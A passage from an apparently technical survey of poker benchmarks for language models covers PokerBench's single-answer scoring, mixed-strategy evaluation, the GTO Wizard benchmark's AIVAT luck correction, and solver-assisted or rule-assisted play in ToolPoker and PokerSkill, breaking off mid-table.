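Fine-tuning doubled Llama 3 8B's action accuracy and tripled its exact-match score. Much of the gain in exact matches came from learning the solver's bet sizes. After the flop, GPT-4's action accuracy was 10.5 points higher than its exact-match score. Only a quarter of the items have a bet or raise as the answer, so GPT-4 chose the right type of action but the wrong amount in about 42% of those items. The fine-tuned Llama 3 made this mistake in about 10% of them.

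### Results at the table

To test whether the score predicts winnings, Zhuang and colleagues saved Llama 3 8B at three stages of fine-tuning and had the versions play each other heads-up, with 50,000 hands in each pairing.

| Training steps | Action accuracy | Against the 800-step version | Against the 1,600-step version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 61.3% | | |
| 1,600 | 69.6% | +35.0 bb/100 | |
| 5,000 | 80.6% | +50.9 bb/100 | +24.8 bb/100 |

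The version with the higher score won every time, although the smallest margin may be only slightly larger than luck could explain. (DeepStack's raw result over a similar number of hands had a margin of error of 22 bb/100, with stacks twice as deep.) The comparison is also narrow, because all three players are versions of the same model, trained on the same answers, and probably play alike in many ways.

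GPT-4, however, beat the 5,000-step version by 22.2 bb/100, even though its action accuracy was 15 points lower. The match was limited to 1,000 hands because of the cost, and if luck played as large a part as in DeepStack's match, the margin of error would be almost 150 bb/100. The result therefore doesn't show which model is better, but the hand records are informative.

GPT-4 often made donk bets, in which a player calls a raise in one betting round and then bets into the raiser at the start of the next. Solvers seldom do this because the raiser usually has the stronger range of hands. The fine-tuned model's training data assumed equilibrium play on both sides, so it included few examples of how to respond. GPT-4 called before the flop in 60 hands, made a donk bet in 15 of them, and won all 15. On the flop and turn, it bet or raised 0.82 times per round, compared with 0.31 for Llama, which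 folded too much.

Before the flop, Llama was the more aggressive player and came out ahead. GPT-4 re-raised only with aces, kings or a suited ace and king, while Llama also re-raised with some weak hands as bluffs. An opponent who noticed that GPT-4 never re-raised as a bluff could fold every time, so GPT-4 would not profit from its best hands.

Zhuang and colleagues compare the match to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player always throws rock and the other splits evenly between rock and scissors. The second player is closer to the equilibrium mix but can only tie or lose. Similarly, a model can move closer to the solver's answers and still lose to a cruder opponent whose habits happen to exploit its remaining weaknesses.

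### Marking a mixed strategy

A more basic problem is that the benchmark accepts only one answer per item, while equilibrium play often mixes two or more actions. Zhuang and colleagues therefore included only decisions in which the solver chooses one action more than half the time, and counted that action as the correct answer. The data file does not record how often the solver chose it.

*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what is lost. A player holds T♥ 8♥ on a flop of 4♠ 3♥ 3♦, and the opponent has checked. The solver bets about half the pot 60% of the time and checks 40% of the time. The hand is weak, so the bet is largely a bluff. As in Kuhn poker, an opponent could exploit a player who bluffed too often or too rarely.

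Under PokerBench's rule, the correct answer would be "bet". The table compares four players who face this decision many times. The last column shows the average difference between the player's and the solver's probabilities across three actions, including folding because it is on the solver's list.

| Player | Average mark | Value lost against equilibrium play | Distance from the solver's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
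| Bets 60%, checks 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Bets 50%, checks 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.07 |
| Always bets | 100% | 0 | 0.27 |
| Always checks | 0% | 0 | 0.40 |

The player who copies the solver's mix exactly scores 60%, while the player who always takes the solver's most frequent action scores 100%. The player who always checks scores zero, although checking is a sound action. The third column is all zeros because departures from the mix are frequency mistakes, which lose no expected value against an equilibrium opponent. Marking by expected value would therefore stop penalising sound actions, but it still wouldn't detect when a player chooses them in the wrong proportions.

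This also makes a good score hard to define. A player who followed the solver's mix exactly would score the average frequency of the most common action, which is between 50% and 100%. Without the frequencies, it is unclear whether the fine-tuned Llama's 80.6% is above or below that player's score.

The test temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, hides the problem further. Zhuang and colleagues set it to 0.1, which raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling. A model whose probabilities are 60 to 40 for betting would therefore bet about 98% of the time (1.5^10 is about 58, so the odds are 58 to 1). The score reflects the model's most likely action and doesn't show whether it would mix actions.

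Zhuang and colleagues argue that any near-equilibrium strategy must agree with their answers and that other strategies are bound to lose in the long run. This is reasonable where the solver almost always chooses the same action, since a different choice is then usually an EV mistake. It fails for the T♥ 8♥ hand, where the only errors are in the proportions. (Full matches have exposed further problems, such as models misreading their cards.)

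### Scoring the proportions

Wang and colleagues ask models for a probability for each action and measure the distance from the solver's mix, as in the table's last column. They also tested whether a solver's knowledge, put into words, brings models closer to that mix. They did not retrain the language models:

1. They collected more than 250 million flop and turn decisions from a commercial solver, with the full mix for each.
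2. They fitted a decision tree to these mixes. Each branching point uses five quantities, such as the hand's chance of winning or the rank of its side card, and sends the hand down each branch with some probability. Each endpoint names a single action, so the mix comes from the probabilities of the routes.
3. For each test hand, they looked for other hands in the same situation that took a different route and that the solver played differently. They turned the contrast into a rule.
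4. They put the rule in the prompt, kept the solver's answer for the test hand hidden, and asked the model for its probabilities.

The averages below cover eight set-ups of models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

| What the prompt contained | Average distance from the solver |
|---|---|
| The situation and the hand | 0.211 |
| The same, plus figures derived from the solver | 0.256 |
| The same situation, plus the hand's route through the tree | 0.173 |
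| The same situation, plus the rule comparing hands | 0.100 |

With three actions, a distance of 0.211 means that about 32% of the probability is on the wrong actions, and 0.100 means about 15%. The models' most likely action matched the solver's 57.2% of the time without help and 76.1% with the rule. The models performed worse when given the raw figures, apparently because they could not identify the relevant ones.

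In one example, the player holds T♦ 9♣ on a flop of 8♠ 6♥ 5♦ and faces a raise. The solver calls 63% of the time, raises again 37% of the time and never folds, because a seven would complete the best possible straight. Without help, GPT-5.5 answered 88% fold and 12% call, a distance of 0.585 from the solver. The rule contrasted the hand with J♣ 4♣, which the solver always folds, and with stronger drawing hands that the solver continues with. GPT-5.5 then answered 59% call and 41% raise, a distance of 0.025.

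That was an EV mistake, which single-answer marking would also have caught. Better evidence about the proportions comes from 230 cases in which the models named the right favourite action whether they had no help, the tree's route or the rule. In these cases, the rule cut the distance from 0.125 with the route alone to 0.076, while PokerBench's action accuracy would have been the same.

The two lowest average distances in the study need some caution because they come from few readable answers. Each set-up faced about 100 test hands, but with the rule in the prompt, the researchers could read only 15 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29 from GPT-5.5 at their high reasoning settings. The rules also depend on solver figures for the hand being played, so the method cannot yet be used in a live game. Only the unaided score of 0.211 measures how well the models play poker on their own.

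Matching a solver's frequencies is also an imperfect standard, because a game can have many equilibria, as Kuhn poker does. A model that followed one equilibrium would lose marks against an answer key based on another.

A model may also state the right proportions but not follow them when it plays. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters with given probabilities, such as one quarter and three quarters. The models made each choice in a new conversation with reasoning switched on. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the likelier letter in all 960 of their answers, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but six. Correct mixing would have produced the less likely letter about 166 times. A poker test that accepts only the solver's most frequent action would give this behaviour full marks.

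When Foster gave the models a random-number tool, the three chose the less likely letter 168 to 179 times. The tool helped less in a game where the models had to work out the mix themselves. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetrical but in only 7% when one prize was larger. In many of its answers without the tool, Gemma 4 calculated the equilibrium mix correctly but then argued for a single action. One of these answers included the words "But since I have to pick one". *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) had already reported that models worked out the correct strategy in a similar game but failed to carry it out. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had studied their past choices could earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of Foster's six models.

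### One score, several skills

Reporting one accuracy figure also assumes that all 11,000 items measure the same ability. *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, a Stanford student project by Sattiraju, tested this assumption with seven newer models. GPT-5 mini had the highest action accuracy, at 59.9%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 59.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B came last at 27.0%. None reached GPT-4's 65.5% from 2024, but these models were given no solved examples first, and the seven did not include the strongest models available.

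Sattiraju used item-response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β))), where θ is the model's ability, β is the item's difficulty and α is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Sattiraju compared a version that gives each model one ability with versions that give it several, by hiding some of the answers and scoring how well each version predicted them. Scores closer to zero are better.

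| Abilities assumed for each model | Prediction score |
|---|---|
| One | −0.883 |
| Two: before and after the flop | −0.791 |
| Four: one for each type of correct action | −0.601 |
| Eleven: action types combined with skills such as bluffing | −0.547 |

When the software was free to find its own groups of items, one ability worked best. Groups defined in advance did better than that, which Sattiraju takes as evidence that a single score hides real differences. But the size of the improvement is misleading, because the one-ability version predicted worse than giving every answer a 50% chance of being correct, which would score −0.693. In a related check, randomly shuffled skill labels produced about half as much improvement as the real ones.

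Qwen2.5-7B's results are easier to interpret because it called most of the time. Its score on items where calling is correct was the highest that any model got on any type of action, but it was the worst of the seven on every other type. Its overall score of 27.0% is barely above the 25% that a model would get by always calling, so its results on calls alone would make it look much more skilled than it is.

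Seven models is a small sample for this kind of analysis, and Sattiraju chose the skill categories in advance. The project also treats all errors alike, because PokerBench does not publish the value of each action. Sattiraju suggests marking answers by the value they lose, which would separate large mistakes from small ones. However, a player who always bets the T♥ 8♥ hand would still get full marks for it.

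## The GTO Wizard Benchmark: full matches against a near-equilibrium program

A full match penalises each mistake in proportion to the chips it loses, which PokerBench's scores cannot do. But luck can outweigh skill over a few thousand hands, so the GTO Wizard Benchmark, which Provost and colleagues released in March 2026, corrects each result for luck. Models play against GTO Wizard AI, a program from the poker-training company where Provost and colleagues work.

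### The match

Each model plays 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em, and both players start every hand with 200 big blinds. At each decision, the model receives a text record of its two cards, the public cards, the stacks, the pot, the legal actions and all the betting in the hand so far. It returns one or two sentences of reasoning and an action. If it bets or raises, it also chooses the amount, which can be any legal size. It has no calculator, other tools or solved examples. It also gets no record of earlier hands, so it cannot learn its opponent's habits.

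The prompt describes the opponent as a solver trying to approximate a Nash equilibrium and gives the model a single aim, to maximise its expected value against that opponent. GTO Wizard AI trained by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself and, like DeepStack, works out its strategy during play. The main published evidence of its strength is a 2022 match against Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018. GTO Wizard AI won by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. Slumbot prepares its strategy in advance for a limited set of bet sizes, so opponents can exploit it by betting other amounts.

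### How many hands luck demands

A strong professional's edge of 5 bb/100 is a twentieth of a big blind per hand, while a player can win or lose 200 big blinds in a single hand. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) simulated a million hands between two copies of a program, with stacks of 100 big blinds. The standard deviation of the result was about 13 big blinds per hand.

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of hands. For 5,000 hands, that is 13/√5,000, or 0.18 big blinds per hand (18 bb/100). The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, about 36 bb/100. Reducing it to 5 bb/100 would take (1.96 × 13/0.05)² hands, or about 260,000. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours to run, so 260,000 hands would cost about $100,000 at the same rate.

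Deeper stacks make the swings larger. The margin of error in DeepStack's match, which was played with stacks of 200 big blinds, implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand. With that standard deviation, the margin of error over 5,000 hands would be about 66 bb/100.

Matches against people have had the same problem. In 2015, four professionals beat the program Claudico by just over 9 bb/100 over 80,000 hands, a margin that players consider huge. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the 95% margin of error for that many hands is also about 9 bb/100, so Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

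### How AIVAT removes luck

AIVAT, short for "action-informed value assessment tool", is the method that Burch and colleagues developed to get more information from each hand. It requires the full strategy of at least one player, meaning the probability of each action with each hand. GTO Wizard has this for its own program, so the language model only has to supply its moves. AIVAT also uses rough estimates of what each situation is worth. After each hand, the calculation runs as follows:

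1. List the cards the program could have held and find the model's result against each. Average these results, giving more weight to cards with which the program was more likely to act as it did. The model could not see the program's cards, so it would have played the same way against all of them.
2. For each deal of the model's cards or the public cards, take the average estimated value over everything that could have come, and subtract the estimated value of what did come. Good cards produce a negative correction and bad cards a positive one.
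3. Do the same for each of the program's actions, using its known probabilities.
4. Add all the corrections to the average from step 1.

Kuhn poker shows why this introduces no bias. Suppose a model is player one and the program plays the equilibrium strategy. The jack is worth −1 chip to the model, the queen −1/3 and the king 7/6, for an average of −1/18. Subtracting each card's value from the average gives corrections of +17/18 for the jack, +5/18 for the queen and −22/18 for the king. The corrections add up to zero and the three cards are equally likely, so the average correction approaches zero over many hands.

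This works even if the estimates are wrong. A tester who wrongly valued the cards at 0, 0 and 3 would get an average of 1 and corrections of +1, +1 and −2, which also add up to zero. Poor estimates remove less luck, and can even add some, but they favour neither player on average.

Now suppose the model bluffs with the jack. The program always calls with the king and calls one time in three with the queen, so it folds a third of the time. The model wins 1 chip after a fold and loses 2 after a call, for an average of −1. Step 3 therefore corrects the result by −2 after a fold and +1 after a call, so the bluff scores −1 either way. Adding 17/18 for the bad card brings the score to −1/18, the value of the game.

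If the model instead checks the jack and then calls a bet, it loses 2 chips. The program's bet needs no correction, because the jack is worth −1 whether the program checks or bets, provided the model folds to a bet. The corrected score is −2 + 17/18, or −19/18, which is exactly 1 chip below the value of the game because the model called instead of folding.

With perfect estimates, then, a single hand would show how much a mistake loses. Burch and colleagues came close to this in Leduc hold'em, a small research game. When both players followed the equilibrium used to make the estimates, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8%. In no-limit hold'em, their estimates came from a simplified game that treated most cards alike, but the standard deviation still fell from 13 big blinds per hand to about 4.

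The number of hands a match needs is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. In hold'em, the standard deviation fell by a factor of 3.2, which cuts the hands needed by about 90%, from 260,000 to about 25,000. Better estimates save more, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that AIVAT was even more effective in DeepStack's matches.

Most of the reduction in the number of hands needed comes from knowing one player's strategy. When Burch and colleagues corrected only for the luck of the cards, the standard deviation fell by 18%, which cuts the number of hands needed by about a third. In matches between two language models, neither player's probabilities are available, so testers may instead use mirrored deals, replaying the same cards with the seats swapped.

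AIVAT is unbiased only if testers settle the value estimates before they see the hands. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, deliberately broke this rule by fitting the estimates to the results of 10,000 hands that Pluribus had played against professionals. All 14 players then appeared to win by more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other estimates, they used the same hands to "prove" that every player had won and that every player had lost. When AIVAT was used properly on that match, it changed Pluribus's result from a raw loss of 7 bb/100 (standard error 8.8) to a win of 4.8 bb/100 (standard error 2.5).

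Stopping a match as soon as the result looks clear can also mislead testers, because an ordinary margin of error is valid only if they chose the number of hands in advance. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, combine AIVAT with margins that remain valid whenever the match stops. They fit the value estimates only to earlier hands, so no hand influences its own correction. Across 15 set-ups of language-model players and 71,439 hands, AIVAT reduced the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by a median factor of 54, compared with a factor of ten in the original hold'em experiment.

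### The scores

The margins below are 1.96 times the standard errors in the appendix to Provost and colleagues' paper. The paper's main table gives standard errors for several OpenAI models but 95% margins for most other players, which makes the OpenAI results look more precise than they are.

| Player | Luck-adjusted result (bb/100) | 95% margin | Raw result (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | ±6.0 | −26.3 |
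| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | ±7.3 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | ±8.6 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | ±10.1 | −12.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | ±4.5 | −30.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | ±12.4 | −53.2 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | ±13.5 | −54.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | ±15.1 | −85.7 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | ±15.0 | −58.7 |
| Always folds | −64.6 | ±3.4 | −63.1 |
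| GPT-4 | −136.2 | ±25.6 | −173.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | ±29.9 | −190.2 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.0 | ±26.2 | −269.3 |
| Acts at random | −284.9 | ±29.6 | −301.7 |
| Always goes all-in | −380.6 | ±4.3 | −332.4 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both won chips from the program. GPT-5.4's published winnings were 29.05 bb/100, but averaging over the hands the program could have held reduces this to 5.52. Subtracting 9.59 for good cards and 13.77 for program actions that happened to favour the model leaves a loss of 17.84.

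The leading models are too close to rank. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differ by 1.8 bb/100, with a 95% margin of error of 9.4. This margin treats the two results as independent, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If the difference is real, confirming it would take about 136,000 hands per model and cost roughly $80,000 in total. GPT-5.3's leads over Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 are also within the margin of error.

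GPT-5.3's lead of 14.8 over Gemini 3.1 Pro is well above its margin of 7.5. Claude Opus 4.6's lead of 10.5 over Gemini only just exceeds its margin of 9.7, so it is less certain, especially with this many possible comparisons. Reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.4, which lost about 40 bb/100 less with it than without it.

Grok 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did no better than folding every hand, within the margin of error. (Always folding loses less than the theoretical 75 bb/100 because the program sometimes folds its small blind first.) GPT-4, which had finished ahead of PokerBench's fine-tuned Llama, lost twice as much as a player who always folds. OpenAI's best result improved from −136 to −16 bb/100 between models released less than three years apart.

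A loss of 16 bb/100 is about three times the rate at which a strong professional usually wins, but GTO Wizard AI is much stronger than a professional's usual opponents. The four specialists who played Libratus lost 14.7 bb/100, and Slumbot lost 19.4 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI. These comparisons are loose, since Libratus was a different program and Slumbot played its match four years earlier. Still, they suggest that the best models of early 2026 were no longer making many large errors.

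Later scores continue the trend only slightly. *PokerSkill*, by Li and colleagues, reports that with the default prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. In June 2026, GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* still described the language models' record as "None have won." For models released since then, the evidence comes from other kinds of match. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra has the highest hold'em rating of 28 models, but those models played each other, so the ratings do not show how much any would lose to a near-equilibrium program.

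### A closed opponent

GTO Wizard AI is a commercial product, and researchers must apply for access. They receive the corrected score without the program's action probabilities, so they cannot repeat the AIVAT calculation. The company may also improve the program, so scores against different versions may not be comparable. The leaderboard lists the version each model faced.

Provost and colleagues state that the program's exploitability is close to zero, but beating Slumbot does not establish this. Act1 and Slumbot were almost level in head-to-head play, although one was far more exploitable than the other. The benchmark can still compare models fairly if they all face the same version of the program. But if that version has weaknesses, a model could happen to exploit them, and its score would overstate how close it is to equilibrium.

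### Misread cards

Some of the errors have little to do with strategy. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as suited (of the same suit) or the reverse. Suited cards are more valuable because they make flushes more often. For example, GPT-5.3 raised with A♥ 6♠ partly because of the hand's "strong suited playability". The mistake usually began before the flop and carried through the rest of the hand.

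Other models misread the cards more seriously. On a board of 2♦ 6♠ 5♠ 5♣ 5♥, GPT-4 concluded that both players had five fives. In an example that *PokerSkill* repeats, Claude Opus 4.6 had a full house, with 4♥ 7♠ on a board of 5♥ 4♣ 3♥ 4♠ 3♠, but described its cards as a king and a queen and its hand as "complete air".

Provost and colleagues think such errors explain only part of the gap between the models and the program. For GPT-5.3, they probably explain little of it. The model loses an average of 0.16 big blinds per hand, so if misreadings in 2% of hands caused the whole loss, each would have to lose 8 big blinds on average. Mistaking an offsuit hand for a suited one should rarely lose that much, since raising or calling is often right with both.

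### Predictable play

The models' remaining weaknesses show up across many hands. Provost and colleagues charted which starting hands GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 raise, call and fold before the flop, and compared these charts with the program's. The models mixed their actions much less than the program did. Facing an opening raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others. GPT-4 did the same in its match against PokerBench's fine-tuned model.

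As with GPT-4, an opponent who notices the habit can fold when GPT-5.3 re-raises. When GPT-5.3 calls, the opponent can infer that it probably does not have one of its best hands, which makes it safer to keep betting. A player who sometimes called with strong hands instead of re-raising would be harder to read.

Provost and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the models reason. The models appear to look for the best action with the cards they hold, without considering how they would play the other hands in their range. But they have little reason to do otherwise, because they are prompted to maximize expected value against a near-equilibrium opponent, and mixing earns nothing extra against such an opponent. The charts therefore show that the models play predictably under these instructions, but Foster's tests with explicit probabilities are better evidence that the models cannot mix when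 they need to.

### EV mistakes and frequency mistakes

An equilibrium player mixes two actions only when both have the same expected value, so mixing earns nothing extra. The opponent's strategy keeps the two values equal, and if the opponent is a program that never changes its strategy, they stay equal however often the model chooses each action. Against such a program, the model loses chips when it chooses a worse action (an EV mistake), but not when it mixes equally good actions in the wrong proportions (a frequency mistake).

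In the Kuhn poker example, suppose the model bets every king, as one equilibrium prescribes, but bluffs with every jack instead of one in three. Each of those bluffs still has a corrected score of −1/18, the same as perfect play, so playing more hands would not reveal the problem. An opponent who noticed it would start calling every bet with the queen. The jack would then lose an average of 2 chips instead of 1, while the king's average winnings would rise by 1/3 of a chip. Since the model holds each card a third of the time, its average result would fall by 2/9 of a chip, from −1/18 to −5/18.

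GTO Wizard AI does not model or adjust to its opponents, so Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark measures only EV mistakes. A future model could avoid these mistakes and lose almost nothing to the program, yet still lose heavily to an opponent who studied its habits. Provost and colleagues consider the current models "likely highly exploitable", but they judged this from the charts and did not measure how much a best response would win.

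The match also does not test whether a model can exploit other players, because the opponent plays near equilibrium and, in any case, a model that sees only the current hand could not identify an opponent's habits. Provost and colleagues hope to add opponent modelling to the benchmark, so that predictable frequencies would begin to hurt a model's results.

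## ToolPoker and PokerSkill: models given a solver or expert rules

Language models can explain bluffing ratios, ranges and pot odds (the price of a call relative to the pot), yet the best models of early 2026 lost to GTO Wizard AI. They may lack some of the knowledge good play requires, or have it and fail to apply it. Two projects provide evidence on this by giving models help and measuring the difference it made. ToolPoker lets a small model consult a solver, and PokerSkill gives leading models advice written by expert players.

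### Three flaws in the reasoning

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues first tested eight models without help. The models played limit Texas hold'em and Leduc hold'em, which has a six-card deck, one private card per player and one public card revealed between two rounds of betting. Their opponents were four programs. Three of them, NFSP, DQN and DMC, had learned by trial and error. The fourth was based on counterfactual regret minimisation, using CFR+ in Leduc and a neural-network version, DeepCFR, in limit hold'em. Each match lasted 100 hands, with every deal played once from each seat.

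All eight models lost to the CFR programs in both games. In Leduc, their losses ranged from 8 chips (GPT-4o and o4-mini) to 114 (Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model). Some of the larger models beat the other programs. In Leduc, GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 chips from NFSP and 60.5 from DQN. Lin and colleagues take such wins as a sign that large models can exploit opponents who stray from equilibrium. But an equilibrium player also profits from an opponent's mistakes without adapting to them. The published prompts also describe only the current hand, so the models had no way to learn an opponent's habits.

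The matches are also too short to rank the models. The figures for Cepheus imply a standard deviation of 4 to 5 big blinds per hand in limit hold'em, or 8 to 10 chips at these stakes. Over 100 independent hands, the 95% margin of error would be 160 to 200 chips, which is more than the 111 chips o4-mini won from DQN or the 105 it lost to NFSP. Playing each deal from both seats removes some of the luck, however.

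Lin and colleagues read the models' reasoning to find out why the models lost, and identified three flaws. The models relied on rules of thumb, got facts wrong, and sometimes chose an action that went against their own reasoning. Lin and colleagues call this last flaw the "knowing–doing gap".

GPT-4o, for example, held K♠ 10♣ in limit hold'em and judged the hand too weak to continue profitably, although it wins about 60% of the time. The model then argued for folding, concluded that calling was best, and folded.

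The example from Qwen2.5-3B fits the description less well. Lin and colleagues say the model recognised a weak hand and raised anyway. But in the reasoning they print, it describes 2♣ 10♥ as a "suited connector" (two cards of the same suit and neighbouring ranks), argues for a raise and raises. The model made a factual error about its hand, then acted consistently with its reasoning. The prompt for both hands also contained an error, stating that each player receives one private card and then listing two.

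Lin and colleagues measured the flaws by having GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 samples of each model's reasoning on three scales, each from 0 to 2, where higher is better. The table shows the results for Leduc.

| Model | Uses principles, not rules of thumb | Gets facts right | Action follows from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
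| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 |

For every model, the gap between reasoning and action is the smallest of the three flaws. A model would score 1.85 if three of its 20 decisions were partly inconsistent and the rest were fully consistent. These models mostly did what they had argued for, but their arguments were flawed.

The consistency scale may exaggerate the gap, because the grading instructions allow at most 1 point when the reasoning supports more than one action. A player who correctly works out that they should bet a hand 60% of the time and check it 40% would lose a point whichever action they chose.

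The grading has other weaknesses. GPT-4.1-mini graded its own reasoning as well as that of the other models. Lin and colleagues also compare the scores with a "professional" standard of 2 on every scale, but that standard comes from 20 explanations they prepared with GPT-5. Perfect scores for these polished explanations show that the grader gives good reasoning high scores, but not that it reliably finds errors.

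### From imitation to solver calls

Lin and colleagues then tried to train the flaws out of Qwen2.5-7B, in two stages:

1. **Imitation.** CFR+ played against an opponent that acted at random. GPT-5-mini wrote an explanation for each of CFR+'s actions, using the hand's chance of winning, the likely hands on each side and the solver's mix of actions. Qwen learned to reproduce about 5,000 of these explanations and actions.
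2. **Reinforcement learning.** Qwen played hands and received a reward for each action, based on the regrets that a CFR solver had calculated. The reward was the action's regret minus the average for all the available actions, divided by their standard deviation. If folding, calling and raising had regrets of 0, 1 and 5, for example, the rewards would be about −0.9, −0.5 and +1.4.

This training changed the model's style more than its accuracy. In Leduc, its score for using principles rose from 0.95 to 1.93, while its score for facts rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. In one hand, the trained model's output gave calling as CFR's best action, although the prompt had ruled out calling. Some of the improvement in style was to be expected, because Lin and colleagues chose the training examples using the same three scales.

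ToolPoker adds a solver that the model consults partway through its reasoning. The model sends a description of the position to a program that returns the solver's action, the chance of winning and both players' ranges, then uses these to finish its reasoning and choose an action. To train the model to do this, Lin and colleagues inserted solver queries into the 5,000 explanations and then used reinforcement learning on 400,000 solved decisions. The model earned 1 point for matching the solver's action and lost 1 for any other action, with further rewards for correct formatting and successful queries.

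The table gives chips won or lost over 100 hands. The averages cover all four opponents.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc, against CFR+ | Leduc, average | Limit, against DeepCFR | Limit, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poker training | −68.5 | −73.0 | −101.0 | −121.6 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | −34.0 | −40.5 | −70.2 | −77.6 |
| ToolPoker | −3.0 | +6.8 | −5.0 | +45.0 |

Most of ToolPoker's strength comes from the solver. A program that copied an equilibrium solver's answers would break even on average against another equilibrium player, and over 100 hands a loss of 3 or 5 chips can't be distinguished from breaking even. ToolPoker's score for facts is also close to perfect because the solver gives the model the same kinds of figures that the grader uses to check those facts.

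The reward for matching the solver's action mattered most. A version trained without it still earned rewards for successful queries, but lost 54.5 chips to CFR+, not much better than with no poker training. Its consistency score fell from 1.91 to 1.45. Access to the solver's answers helped little unless the model was also trained to follow them. Removing either of the other two rewards worsened the result against CFR+ by at most 2.5 chips.

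Even the full version of ToolPoker sometimes received the solver's action and chose a different one. This shows a gap between knowing and doing more clearly than the earlier examples, because the correct answer was already in the model's text. In other hands, the model described its cards wrongly to the solver, so it got the solution to a different problem.

The reward for matching one recorded action also discourages mixing, much as PokerBench's scoring does. Suppose the solver bets 60% of the time and checks 40%, and the recorded actions follow that mix. A model that always bets averages 0.2 points per decision. A model that independently mixes in the same proportions matches the record only 52% of the time and averages 0.04.

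### PokerSkill's labels, advice and budgets

Li and colleagues start from the view that leading models already know a great deal about poker and have trouble deciding which principle applies. The public cards may favour a bet, for example, while the opponent's earlier betting favours a check. PokerSkill leaves much of this choice to ordinary code, which carries out the same steps at each decision:

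1. It labels the situation, using 23 classes of hand and about 60 betting sequences, along with the type of board, the player's position and the size of the stacks relative to the pot.
2. It looks up the advice for those labels in a library written by experienced players on the team. Before the flop, this is a table of action frequencies for one of 12 situations. After the flop, it combines general principles with advice on the particular hand and board, and on the river it adds guidance on bluffing and on calling possible bluffs.
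3. It calculates how much more betting the hand can support.
4. It lists the actions it considers reasonable, and the model picks one.

For the third step, each hand has an attack budget for its own bets and a defence budget for calling the opponent's. Larger bets use up more of a budget. For example, in a pot with one raise before the flop, a hand that pairs the highest card on the board and has the best possible side card starts with an attack budget of 3. Bets of a third of the pot, two thirds and the whole pot use about 0.70, 0.85 and 1.25. These add up to 2.8, so the hand can make all three bets, one in each round from the flop onward. A hand with no pair, no high cards and no chance of a straight or flush has a defence budget of zero and should fold to any bet.

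Li and colleagues publish the full record of a hand in which GPT-5.5 held 5♣ 4♣ in the big blind. The opponent raised to 2.75 big blinds, and GPT-5.5 re-raised to 9, giving "GTO range table" as its entire reason. The opponent called.

The flop was 7♠ 6♥ J♣, so any three or eight would complete a straight. The code labelled the hand a "strong draw", set an attack budget of 5 and offered one option, a bet of a quarter of the pot. GPT-5.5 bet 5, and the opponent called. The turn was 6♣. The hand had 4.5 of its attack budget left, but the advice was to bet less often when the turn pairs the board, and the only option listed was to check. Both players checked.

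The river was 9♥, which did not complete the straight. The code now labelled the hand "trash" and offered three options: a large bluff, a small bet or a check. GPT-5.5 bet 21 into a pot of 28. It reasoned that the hand would almost never win if it checked, and that the opponent probably had no strong hand after checking the turn. This was the model's only real choice of action after the flop was dealt.

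The river prompt contains two contradictory rules for how often to bluff. For a pot-sized bet, one rule gives two strong hands for every bluff, which is the correct ratio and makes a third of the bets bluffs. The other gives the share of bluffs as the bet divided by the sum of the pot and the bet, which would make it half. That formula actually gives the number of bluffs per strong hand. Even with the correct ratio, the model sees only one hand at a time and has no record of how often it bluffs with other hands.

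### The scores

Li and colleagues tested three models against GTO Wizard AI. They used at least 5,000 hands for each set-up and applied AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck on the results. The table gives results in mbb/hand (tenths of a bb/100). The first two result columns show standard errors, and the last shows a 95% margin calculated from them.

| Player | Default prompt | With PokerSkill | Improvement |
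|---|---|---|---|
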